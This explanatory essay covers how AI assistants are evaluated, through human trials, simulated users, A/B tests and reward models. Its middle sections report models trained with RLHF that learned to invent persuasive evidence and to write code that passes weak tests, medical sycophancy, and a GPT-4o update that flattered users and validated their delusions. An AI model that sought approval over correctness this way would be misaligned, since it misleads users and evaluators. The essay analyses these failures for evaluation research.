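People who used a model were worse at naming the condition than people who didn't, and no better at deciding what to do. Anyone who had tested only the models would have expected them to help.

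Part of the drop in accuracy occurred because the models now had to work from what participants chose to tell them. They named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73 per cent of conversations, down from about 95 per cent. The rest of the drop occurred because at least roughly half of the participants whose transcripts contained a correct condition didn't give one in their answers. A language-model judge that looked for the right condition in the transcript would have passed about twice as many conversations as the participants' answers justified.

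Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives an example of the first loss. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room. The sudden onset was a major clue to the diagnosis, but someone who isn't a doctor has no way of knowing that, so a good assistant would have asked how the headache began.

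Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg quoted by heise, finds the comparison with the model alone somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those prompts. That objection is fair, so 94.9 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to what an assistant could achieve with ordinary users. The comparison with the control group doesn't depend on that figure. Participants were also acting out symptoms they didn't have, so they couldn't answer questions the scenario didn't cover.

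The researchers ran the trial in late 2024. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out that the trial included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and gave the models no instructions for dealing with patients. Newer models might do better, but more knowledge alone wouldn't help much, because the tested models already recognised nearly every condition from a full description.

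*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 patient descriptions, ten times each. The best version chose the right level of care 74 per cent of the time, and newer versions were no better overall. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios in response to a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. The test in that report had forced the model to pick a letter from A to D and barred it from asking questions. The five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages written as a patient would write them than on exam-style prompts. An artificial test can therefore understate an assistant's performance as well as overstate it. Neither study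 had human participants, so neither can show whether people now understand and follow the advice.

Two trials tested whether a language model helps medical students, and their results differ. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on case descriptions, half of them with a model. Students ranked the correct condition first in 77.5 per cent of cases with the model and 32.4 per cent without it. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot study, teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every team with a model chose the wrong answer. Students in both groups were more confident afterwards. Perhaps a model helps most when the user has a complete written case and time to read the reply, unlike the traveller,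 who is standing on a platform and unsure which details matter.

A trial in China should be more informative. According to Veeva's entry for the trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, it will compare members of the public using the DeepSeek model with others using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors' decisions. Participants will guess before they get any help, so the researchers can separate what people learned from what they already knew.

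### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Known answers can also show whether training has improved an assistant or only made it more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge their outputs from before and after the training.

In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers to the questions and could run a full set of tests on each program.

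They trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models, and the other used one built for this task. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

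| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One of these passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3 per cent.

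The cause is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories off after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000, so in most cases the model couldn't have known the answer. The reward models never saw the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, which makes sense for a model that has to guess.

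Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model that could read them. Correctness rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of correctness falling as reward rose didn't return, so the choice of model or prompt must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about 30 per cent of the programming problems had been cut short too. The original researchers replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators often can't check a long document.

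The critique seems right that the experiment doesn't show whether, or how much, ordinary training makes assistants misleading. But it does show that a model trained by a judge without access to the facts may learn to be persuasive instead of correct, and annotators who have never seen the traveller's tickets are in much the same position as that judge. The human results are also still valid measurements. People approved more of the outputs after training, and without the answer key the researchers would have reported an improvement.

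### Letting a program play the user

Trials with people are slow, and a developer may want to test a new version every day. A *user simulator* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the user so that conversations can run without people.

*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post about two research projects, says the simulator's prompt contains a role, such as a person seeking help with a task, and facts that the assistant can't see. One simulated traveller wanted a trip for two people to two cities in New York, with Mexican and Indian food and a budget of $6,300. The prompt also tells the simulator to be vague at first and reveal details gradually, so that the assistant has to ask for them. The simulated traveller also graded each of the assistant's steps out of 5 and gave up when the grades showed that it had run out of patience.

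τ-bench, a test for customer-service assistants from the company Sierra, decides whether a conversation succeeded by checking a database instead of judging the conversation itself. A simulated customer asks to change a flight or return a purchase, and the assistant can look up and edit entries in the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, and the assistant fails if the two differ, however polite it was. For example, if the customer wanted a seat on the next flight at no extra cost, the right booking should exist, the charge should be zero and nothing else should have changed.

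Checking the database works better for actions than for information. When a passenger learns that she can claim €20, nothing in the railway's database changes. A program can search the assistant's replies for "€20", and τ-bench does something similar when a customer needs a particular fact, but this scores what the assistant wrote rather than what the user learned. In the Oxford trial, such a score would have greatly overstated what people learned.

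### One complete prompt or several turns

Simulators also let researchers test how much worse an assistant performs when the user reveals a request gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete requests with checkable results into pieces. A simulated user revealed one piece at a time, and the researchers compared the results with those for the complete request. They also gave the model all the pieces in a single message, to see whether any drop in performance came from the conversation or just from the rewording.

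The traveller's request would be easy to split into separate facts: she missed a connection because her first train was 20 minutes late, she will arrive 90 minutes late, each ticket cost €40, and a booking site combined the tickets and sold them to her in one purchase. Given all the facts together, an assistant might correctly answer "€140 from the booking site" 90 per cent of the time. If it answered correctly only 63 per cent of the time when given the facts one by one, its score would have fallen by 27 percentage points, or 30 per cent. An assistant that guesses after the first fact might say €20 from the railway, and then defend that answer when she mentions the booking site.

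*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested later models by taking single requests from an existing test and putting up to seven related requests, with replies already filled in, before each one. Every request made sense without the others, so the model never had to combine information from several requests. A language-model judge compared the model's final reply with its reply to the same request without the earlier conversation. If the earlier conversation made no difference, the final reply should win half the time.

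It won 40.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. The win rate was below 50 per cent for most of the ten models, although it reached 53.2 per cent for one small model, Qwen 3 8B. In a second comparison, against a fixed set of replies from an older model, GPT-5 Chat won 88.5 per cent of the time on single requests and 83.5 per cent at the end of a conversation. GPT-5.2's win rate fell by only about one point.

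The gap was smaller for GPT-5.2, but the test was an easy version of the problem. Graf and colleagues measured whether earlier conversation makes a reply less appealing to a judge. They didn't measure whether a model can work out what someone needs from incomplete messages, so a model could score 50 per cent without ever asking the traveller about her tickets. They also didn't measure whether the final reply is true.

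In a single-prompt test, the user also has no chance to push back. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) examines medical sycophancy, where a model's answer shifts towards the user's mistaken medical belief. The experiments varied the user's role, any evidence the user offered, whether the model had reference material, and whether the claim came in the first message or after the model had answered. Models shifted this way 2.8 times as often over several turns as in a single turn. If the traveller replies that a friend got €80 back for the same thing, an assistant that passed every single-prompt test may change its correct answer to agree with her.

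### How simulated users differ from people

The blog post on multi-turn evaluation reports that crowdworkers in CollabLLM, one of the two projects, paid less attention to grammar than simulated users and wrote shorter, more broken sentences. They also changed direction without warning and expressed more emotion. An assistant that does well with simulated users may therefore do worse with a stranded passenger who types "so do i get money or not".

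Some of these differences are easy to reduce. Researchers have started training simulators on messages from real users, which should make them write more like people. What someone believes after reading a reply is harder to simulate. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* notes that a simulator's prompt can include a reference answer for assessing the assistant. A simulated traveller who knows that the answer is €20 will object to a promise of €80, which a real traveller who doesn't know the answer would accept. The evaluator can keep the answer out of the prompt and use it only for scoring, but the simulator's training data may have included the regulation. The simulator is also unlikely to overlook a diagnosis in the middle of a long reply, as many of the Oxford participants apparently did. The Oxford researchers concluded that simulated conversations aren't enough and that medical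 assistants need testing with real users before deployment.

A team can still use simulated users to estimate what would have happened if the assistant had asked about the tickets instead of explaining the conditions of carriage, which logs can't show. Before relying on that estimate, the team can give the same known-answer tasks to simulated users and to people. Suppose people get the right answer 50 per cent of the time with assistant A and 60 per cent with assistant B, while simulated users get it 80 per cent of the time with A and 75 per cent with B. The simulation overestimates both success rates, which the team could allow for, but it also ranks the assistants in the wrong order. If simulated users and people produce the same ranking for several pairs of assistants, the team can reasonably use the simulation to decide which versions are worth testing with people.

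## Comparing two assistants with live users

Once a new version has done well in simulations, a team can test it with real users. In an *A/B test*, the team randomly gives some users the current assistant, A, and others the new one, B, over the same days. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in resolution between the groups should come from the change of assistant.

### Setting up the test

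The program should give each user the same version for the whole test. If it picked a version at random for each conversation, the traveller could ask A about her refund without getting the answer she needed, then return the next day and be given B. The team could not tell which version had led her to return.

The analysis should also count users rather than conversations, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested a mental-health chatbot called Ash on about 6,700 users per group, who averaged more than eight sessions each. They warn that treating every session as independent would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. A team comparing two identical assistants would then find a "significant" difference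 nearly half the time, instead of 5 per cent of the time. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of a user's sessions turn out alike. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing one session per user.

The team should choose its deciding measure before the test starts. Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of measures for each experiment, according to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017). About one in 20 of the measures that a change doesn't affect will look significant by chance, so a team that chooses afterwards can nearly always find an apparent success. The team should also set the length of the test in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely. Even when both are set in advance, a significant result can be due to chance. One of Bing's key measures improved with a p-value of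 0.029, but the gain disappeared when the Bing team repeated the test with twice as many users.

A railway's plan might look like this:

- **Deciding measure.** The share of users whose need the assistant resolved, judged from one randomly chosen conversation per user.
- **Measures that could reveal a false gain.** Repeat contacts about the same need, phone calls, complaints, and wrong answers in a hand-checked sample.
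- **Data checks.** The number of users in each group, and the share of conversations missing from the logs.

The data checks can reverse a result. Microsoft's MSN website tested a longer slideshow on its home page, and engagement seemed to fall. But the group that saw it had fewer users than it should have. The longer slideshow had made some people so active that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them. After the team corrected the filter, the test showed a big increase in engagement.

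A resolution rate can be misleading on its own, because a change to the assistant can affect both the numerator and the denominator. When MSN moved a group of links higher up the page, the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40 per cent, because clicks rose by 74 per cent while displays rose by 200 per cent. Suppose assistant A's users bring one need each and A resolves 62 per cent of them, while assistant B's users come to trust it and bring 1.5 needs each, of which B resolves 56 per cent. B has the lower rate but resolves 0.84 needs per user, compared with 0.62 for A. A team should therefore report the number of needs as well as the share resolved.

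### The bug that looked like a success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. The bug therefore counted as a success by the two main long-term goals of Bing's executives, which were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

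People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements also looked more relevant beside the bad results, so people clicked on more of them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

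Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. If people then cut back to nine sessions a month, the total drops to 19,800, lower than before the bug. The extra queries appear on the first day, but people may take weeks to change their habits, so a short test could easily miss the drop in sessions.

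A team can't use the number of users to decide an A/B test, because the team itself sets the size of each group. Queries per session should fall when people find answers sooner, but they also fall when people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues would aim to reduce them only where users still complete their tasks. Sessions per user should rise, assuming satisfied people come back, and Bing made that metric a key part of the measure it used to decide A/B tests. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to measure tasks per user but had no good way to identify tasks.

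Running a test for longer usually gives a more precise result, but this helps little when the measure is sessions per user. Over 31 days, the variation between Bing's users grew faster than their average number of sessions, so the estimate of the percentage change became hardly any more precise. A team that needs more precision has to include more users from the start. The effects of a test can also outlast it. Three months after a bug gave people a very bad experience, their use of Bing still hadn't fully recovered. Each new test therefore needs freshly drawn groups, or lingering damage from the last one will affect the comparison.

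### When people come back to an assistant

More turns per conversation can mean that the assistant is failing, as it did with the traveller, that someone is enjoying the history of railways, or that someone lonely has come to depend on the assistant. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, so a team should treat it as a measure of effort and read a sample of the longer conversations.

Return visits are harder to interpret than they were for Bing. If the traveller returns the next day with the same question about her refund, sessions per user goes up because the assistant failed. Counting new needs per user separately from returns to an old need would avoid this problem. Whether more return visits are a good sign also depends on the product. A satisfied user of a general assistant may bring it the next problem, but a passenger whose refund is settled has no reason to contact the railway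 again.

The results for Ash look like the pattern Bing wanted. The share of users who returned within a week was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version, while sessions were 19 per cent shorter and total active time hardly changed. Users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. But people may return for reasons other than being helped. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues chose replies using a mixture of 26 signals, and then using only the signal for whether the user would agree with the assistant. That signal alone produced 95 per cent of the mixture's predicted gain in retention. The live test didn't measure whether users' depression improved, so it can't show how much the extra visits helped them.

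OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a trial of a GPT-4o update with a small number of users, which looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their impressions were the only warning because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI launched the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, adds that this version had been the favourite in the tests because users returned more often.

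A quick return may not even predict continued use. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours, then compared its scores with engagement over seven days in live tests. In 31 of the latest batch's 35 comparisons between models from different capability tiers, the classifier's score pointed in the opposite direction from engagement. Adding other information, above all the model's tier, removed these errors. The researchers also caution that people may come back within six hours because the assistant wasn't useful, and that engagement is not the same as welfare.

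### Predicting who goes elsewhere

A failed search may send the user to a competitor, but the first search engine usually has no record of the switch. In 2015 the Russian search company Yandex proposed estimating how likely users are to switch. Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues described the method in *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*. They used records from people who had installed Yandex's browser or toolbar, which showed when they moved to another engine in the middle of a session. They trained a classifier on the order and timing of each user's actions, the length of the queries and the number of sessions that day, so that it could estimate the chance of a switch in anyone's session. Their measure, pSwitch, is the average of these estimates, and a lower value is better.

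The researchers tried it on eight A/B tests in which experts had already labelled the change as an improvement or a deterioration. These are the numbers of tests in which each measure gave a statistically significant result:

| Measure | Right direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| pSwitch | 5 | 0 |
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 |
| Share of searches abandoned | 4 | 1 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 |

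Eight tests are too few for a firm ranking, but sessions per user seems to be safe but insensitive, while measures based on single queries can mislead. An earlier form of pSwitch was also wrong in one test. It treated clicks on advertisements and on special results, such as images, as separate kinds of action. The test changed how those special results worked, so the measure responded to the new layout instead of to users' satisfaction. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes tests that use active days and sessions per user to measure the effect of suggested opening messages. A similar problem could arise there, because suggestions may raise both measures by giving people something to click, whether or not the conversations help.

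The traveller went elsewhere by phoning the railway. A railway could link its chat and phone records and learn to predict such calls. The maker of a general assistant would instead need volunteers who share their browsing. Some of those volunteers will use a search engine only to check a good answer, so a prediction that a user will go elsewhere is evidence that the assistant failed, but not proof.

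### How many users a test needs

Suppose the railway's assistant resolves 62 per cent of needs and the team hopes that B will resolve 63 per cent. The team accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if B is no different (the *significance level*) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the *power*). With one conversation per user, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

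users, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the team can observe resolution exactly, this is 7.84 × (0.2356 + 0.2331) / 0.01², or about 37,000 users per group. A survey that only 5 per cent of users answer would need about 740,000 per group, even if the people who answered were typical.

A language-model judge can label every conversation, but its errors make the measured difference between the assistants smaller than the real one. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, would pass 67.2 per cent of A's conversations and 67.8 per cent of B's, a difference of 0.6 points.

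| True improvement | Users per group, resolution observed exactly | Users per group, with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 62% to 63% | 37,000 | 96,000 |
| 62% to 67% | 1,400 | 3,700 |

Correcting the two rates for the judge's errors doesn't reduce these numbers, because the correction increases the difference between the rates and its margin of error by the same factor.

If the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, adding users won't correct the bias. If B resolves no more needs than A but the judge's specificity is 0.68 for B, the judge will pass 68.0 per cent of B's conversations, a false gain of nearly 0.8 percentage points. With 96,000 users per group, the team would find this false gain statistically significant about 94 per cent of the time.

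People could label conversations from both groups without knowing which version produced them, but they would have to read about 22,000 per group to find the roughly 8,400 unresolved ones needed to reliably detect such a small change in specificity. A team with a judge this inaccurate shouldn't base a launch on a one-point gain. It could look for larger improvements, or use the judge to choose candidates and then verify outcomes for fewer users.

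Tests that are too small cause the opposite mistake. In one MSN test, page views rose by 0.5 per cent, which would matter to the business, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The test only had enough users to detect a change of 7.8 per cent or more, so it couldn't show that page views had stayed the same.

### Live tests of support assistants

Few published tests come close to measuring resolution, and most of those that do are from customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compared a new language-model agent with an older scripted bot in answering questions about a company's referral bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned customers to one or the other for eight days, which gave about 17,500 conversations per group.

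| | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contact because a closed conversation isn't necessarily a resolved one. If the agent had been closing conversations while customers were still stuck, more of them should have come back, but fewer did. The reviewers, who didn't know which system they were assessing, also found fewer errors. Both results make a false gain unlikely, though customers who gave up altogether wouldn't appear among the repeat contacts. Ratings alone would have given the company no reason to switch, since satisfaction fell slightly. That drop wasn't statistically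 significant, and only about one customer in ten gave a rating.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) shows why a team should measure what happens to customers as well as what the assistant writes. In a test with about 1,330 users per group, the share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6 to 2.5 per cent, but the share of users actually handed over fell only from 8.6 to 8.2 per cent. A team counting only the offers could have wrongly concluded that far fewer people needed human help. The share of users who solved the problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, with a confidence interval from −2 to +12, so the test was too small to establish whether this most important measure had really improved.

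Before their main test, Stoianov and colleagues also tried several versions of their agent on live customers. They had trained one version to match how human operators answer. In offline comparisons, a judge calibrated against human ratings preferred this version's replies to those of the eventual winner 74 per cent of the time, excluding ties. But with live customers, this version closed 78.6 per cent of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4 per cent for the winner, and reviewers found critical errors in 2.8 per cent of its conversations, compared with 0.9 per cent for the winner.

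## Finding the unhelpfulness that reward models miss

The version of Stoianov and colleagues' agent that won most of the offline comparisons closed fewer conversations with live customers and made more critical errors. A reward model trained on similar comparisons would probably have favoured it too, partly because comparisons leave out some information no matter how many a team collects, and partly because certain failures are hard to see in a single reply.

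### The missing constant

Suppose we add a number c(x) to every score that a reward model gives to replies in conversation x. The number can differ between conversations, but it has to be the same for all replies to the same conversation so far. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an annotator prefers reply 1 becomes

sigmoid([r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)]) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

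The constant cancels, so every predicted preference and the training loss stay the same, and we can't determine which set of scores is right from any number of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, states this as a lemma. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes out the algebra for rankings of any number of replies.

The missing constant does little harm to training. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows in a second lemma that both sets of scores lead to the same ideal assistant, because each reply competes only with other replies to the same conversation. But the missing constant does harm measurement, because a team can't decide that a score of 2 means "helpful", or conclude from the traveller's higher scores that she got better help than another user. The reward model in the SPUR comparison had this problem,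 since it needed a cut-off that its training hadn't supplied.

In practice, a single network scores all conversations, so its scores may contain some information about which replies are adequate, but the comparisons don't test that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than reading its raw scores as absolute values.

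Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a simple remedy, which is to let annotators reject all the replies. Rejection gets a score of 0, and every other score becomes

R(x, y) = ln P(annotator chooses y) − ln P(annotator rejects all)

A reply with a positive score is acceptable, and one with a negative score isn't. Suppose 100 annotators see the explanation of conditions of carriage and the question about who sold the tickets. These are two possible results:

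| | Choose the explanation | Choose the question | Reject both | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 48 | 32 | 20 | 0.88 and 0.47 |
| Neither acceptable | 24 | 16 | 60 | −0.92 and −1.32 |

In both rows, 60 per cent of the annotators who choose a reply prefer the explanation, so an ordinary reward model would learn the same thing from each. Dataset creators often discard the information that distinguishes the two rows. NVIDIA did this with HelpSteer3-Preference and, according to Rho and Lee, with its predecessor.

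Without a zero point, generating more candidates can make an unacceptable choice more likely. In Rho and Lee's experiments, picking the highest-scoring of 32 replies led to more than twice as many unacceptable choices as generating only one. A version that could decline to answer made 70 per cent fewer such errors. Rho and Lee measured these gains on a task based on the sentiment of film reviews, so we don't know how large they would be for questions like the traveller's.

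### What happens after the reply

Even annotators who can reject both replies judge them before the conversation continues. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the railway owes money to half of the travellers who ask this question, the booking site to a quarter and nobody to the rest. An assistant that tells everyone to claim from the railway is right 50 per cent of the time. Another assistant first asks who sold the tickets. If 90 per cent of users reply and it gives 90 per cent of those users the right answer, it resolves 81 per cent of the needs.

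The question is the better reply, but all its value comes in the next turn. If annotators try to imagine that turn, the dataset records only their guess about what would happen.

A reward model also has to give the same score to the same text. Two travellers with different tickets can write identical messages and receive identical replies promising €80, even though that promise is correct for only one of them. Collecting more ratings of that text won't help, because it doesn't include the ticket details.

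A defender of reward models could fairly answer that these are limits of comparing single replies, and that developers can train reward models on other data.

| What the rater does | Does it show whether the need was met? | Does it cover later turns? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two replies | No | No |
| Chooses one of two replies or rejects both | Only whether the rater finds a reply acceptable | No |
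| Rates one reply from 1 to 5 | Only whether the rater finds it acceptable | No |
| Chooses between two whole conversations | No, because both may have failed | Yes |
| Checks a whole conversation against a rubric | Yes, if the rubric has the right requirements | Yes |

A *rubric* is a list of requirements, such as "finds out who sold the tickets" and "gives the right amount". Rubrics could supply most of what is missing, but someone has to write one for each kind of need and know the correct answer. Absolute ratings take less work but are less consistent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a rater may be sure which of two replies is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1. Whole conversations take longer to read than single replies. Developers therefore have practical reasons to keep comparing single replies, even though they could collect better evidence.

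### Training a reward model on users' reactions

For their reward model, WILDREWARD, Peng and colleagues wanted to use what people write after a reply instead of paying annotators. They first had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82 per cent were neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive. Of the neutral messages the researchers read, 86 per cent were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

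They then sorted follow-ups into five levels: rejecting the reply, correcting an error, neutral, engaging positively and expressing satisfaction. They told the labelling model to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence for another label. The researchers moved about 12,300 neutral messages to the positive group because each closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it. They checked 20 examples of this pattern, and 90 per cent supported it. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labelled cases.

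The positive labels call for some caution. The 12,300 additions enlarged the positive group by 29 per cent, so it should contain about 55,000 cases, compared with about 131,000 negative ones. At the first sample's rate, there would have been fewer than 8,000 positive cases. One likely reason for the difference is that the labelling prompt let the model judge the reply itself when a user's message was unclear, and choose a positive label if the reply was good or a negative one if it was poor. Some of the "user feedback" is therefore probably the labelling model's own opinion.

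Training uses *ordinal regression*, which learns from ordered labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The four remaining levels become the numbers 1 to 4. For each reply, the model estimates the chance that the user's reaction is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the user engaged positively (level 3), the first two chances should have been high and the last low. The loss is −ln(0.9) − ln(0.6) − ln(1 − 0.1), or about 0.72. Most of it comes from the 0.6, so that estimate changes most. Nothing cancels in this loss, and a score always means the expected level of the user's reaction.

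As with other measures based on follow-ups, users who left or moved on without comment are mostly missing.

Peng and colleagues compared the result with eight ordinary reward models. The figures are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to pick | Eight ordinary models | WILDREWARD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The better reply in a varied set of pairs | 84.8–95.1 | 86.0 |
| PPE Human | The reply people preferred | 59.2–64.6 | 62.5 |
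| JudgeBench | The correct answer to a difficult question | 59.7–70.2 | 66.0 |
| PPE Correctness | A correct reply from several candidates | 60.6–64.4 | 65.6 |
| RM-Bench Hard | The correct reply when style and length favour the wrong one | 42.1–62.8 | 69.7 |

On most of these tests, training on reactions did about as well as training on human preference pairs. The clear gain was on RM-Bench Hard. Three of the eight ordinary models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing on that test, which is direct evidence that reward models can favour a well-presented wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the gain came from real users complaining about long, incorrect replies. That seems reasonable, though the labelling model's opinions could also have helped.

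In the test closest to our question, the models predicted how users had received 948 replies, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reactions. For each model, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen well-received reply would score higher than a randomly chosen badly received one. The two replies would usually come from different conversations, so the missing constant matters. WILDREWARD did significantly better than the ordinary models.

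But the test resembled WILDREWARD's training, because much the same procedure had produced the labels for both. The researchers also removed complaints that they thought reflected only personal preference, which makes the labels a cleaner measure of quality but a less complete record of dissatisfaction. The result supports using absolute labels to compare replies across conversations, but it doesn't show that WILDREWARD can identify resolved needs, because nobody checked whether the users got what they needed.

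Two further results suggest that the signal is useful. Models trained on the same amount of data did better when the data came from ten times as many users. When the researchers used WILDREWARD to choose replies for training a Llama model, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With an ordinary reward model, it rose to 60.4.

### When users complain about the right reply

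Users sometimes react badly when an assistant correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for these cases, and it corrected about 572 labels, or three in every thousand. When they retrained the smaller version of WILDREWARD without the corrections, its accuracy on pairs where the assistant should refuse fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, because the misleading complaints had trained it to prefer the harmful answer.

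The corrections also lowered accuracy on pairs where the request was harmless and the assistant should answer, from 97.0 per cent to 72.0 per cent. The corrected model was better overall but more likely to favour unnecessary refusals.

This check covers only refusals. If an assistant correctly tells the traveller that nobody owes her anything and she writes back that this is outrageous, the procedure could label the reply as rejected. Correct answers that people don't want to hear are probably more common than justified refusals in a railway's logs. A team could look for them by having someone who knows the facts check a sample of the complaints.

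### Predicting satisfaction from the course of a conversation

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, judged conversations by how they develop instead of what the messages say. Their method is called TRACE but is unrelated to the system of that name for diagnosing assistants' failures. It turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. It then measures features such as how similar the assistant's replies are to each other, how far they stray from the user's goal and how long the pauses last.

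Crowdworkers held about 2,100 conversations with an assistant, averaging 8.7 turns, wrote down what they had wanted and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a model to predict the rating from the measurements. They tested it on pairs of conversations with different ratings, using people it hadn't seen in training. The average share of pairs it put in the right order was:

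| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.2% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.0% |
| Both combined | 80.2% |

The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant, but combining them clearly helped. The two methods made different predictions on 38.7 per cent of the pairs. The measurements did better on brainstorming, and the language model did better on accessibility support, where users tended to state their satisfaction more openly.

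Repetition was one of the clearest warning signs of a low rating. When the similarity between the assistant's two most alike replies was 0.1 higher (on a scale where identical replies score 1), the rating was about half a point lower. Length may explain some of this, because longer conversations have more pairs of replies that could be alike and also got lower ratings. In brainstorming, neither length nor repetition had a significant linear relationship with satisfaction.

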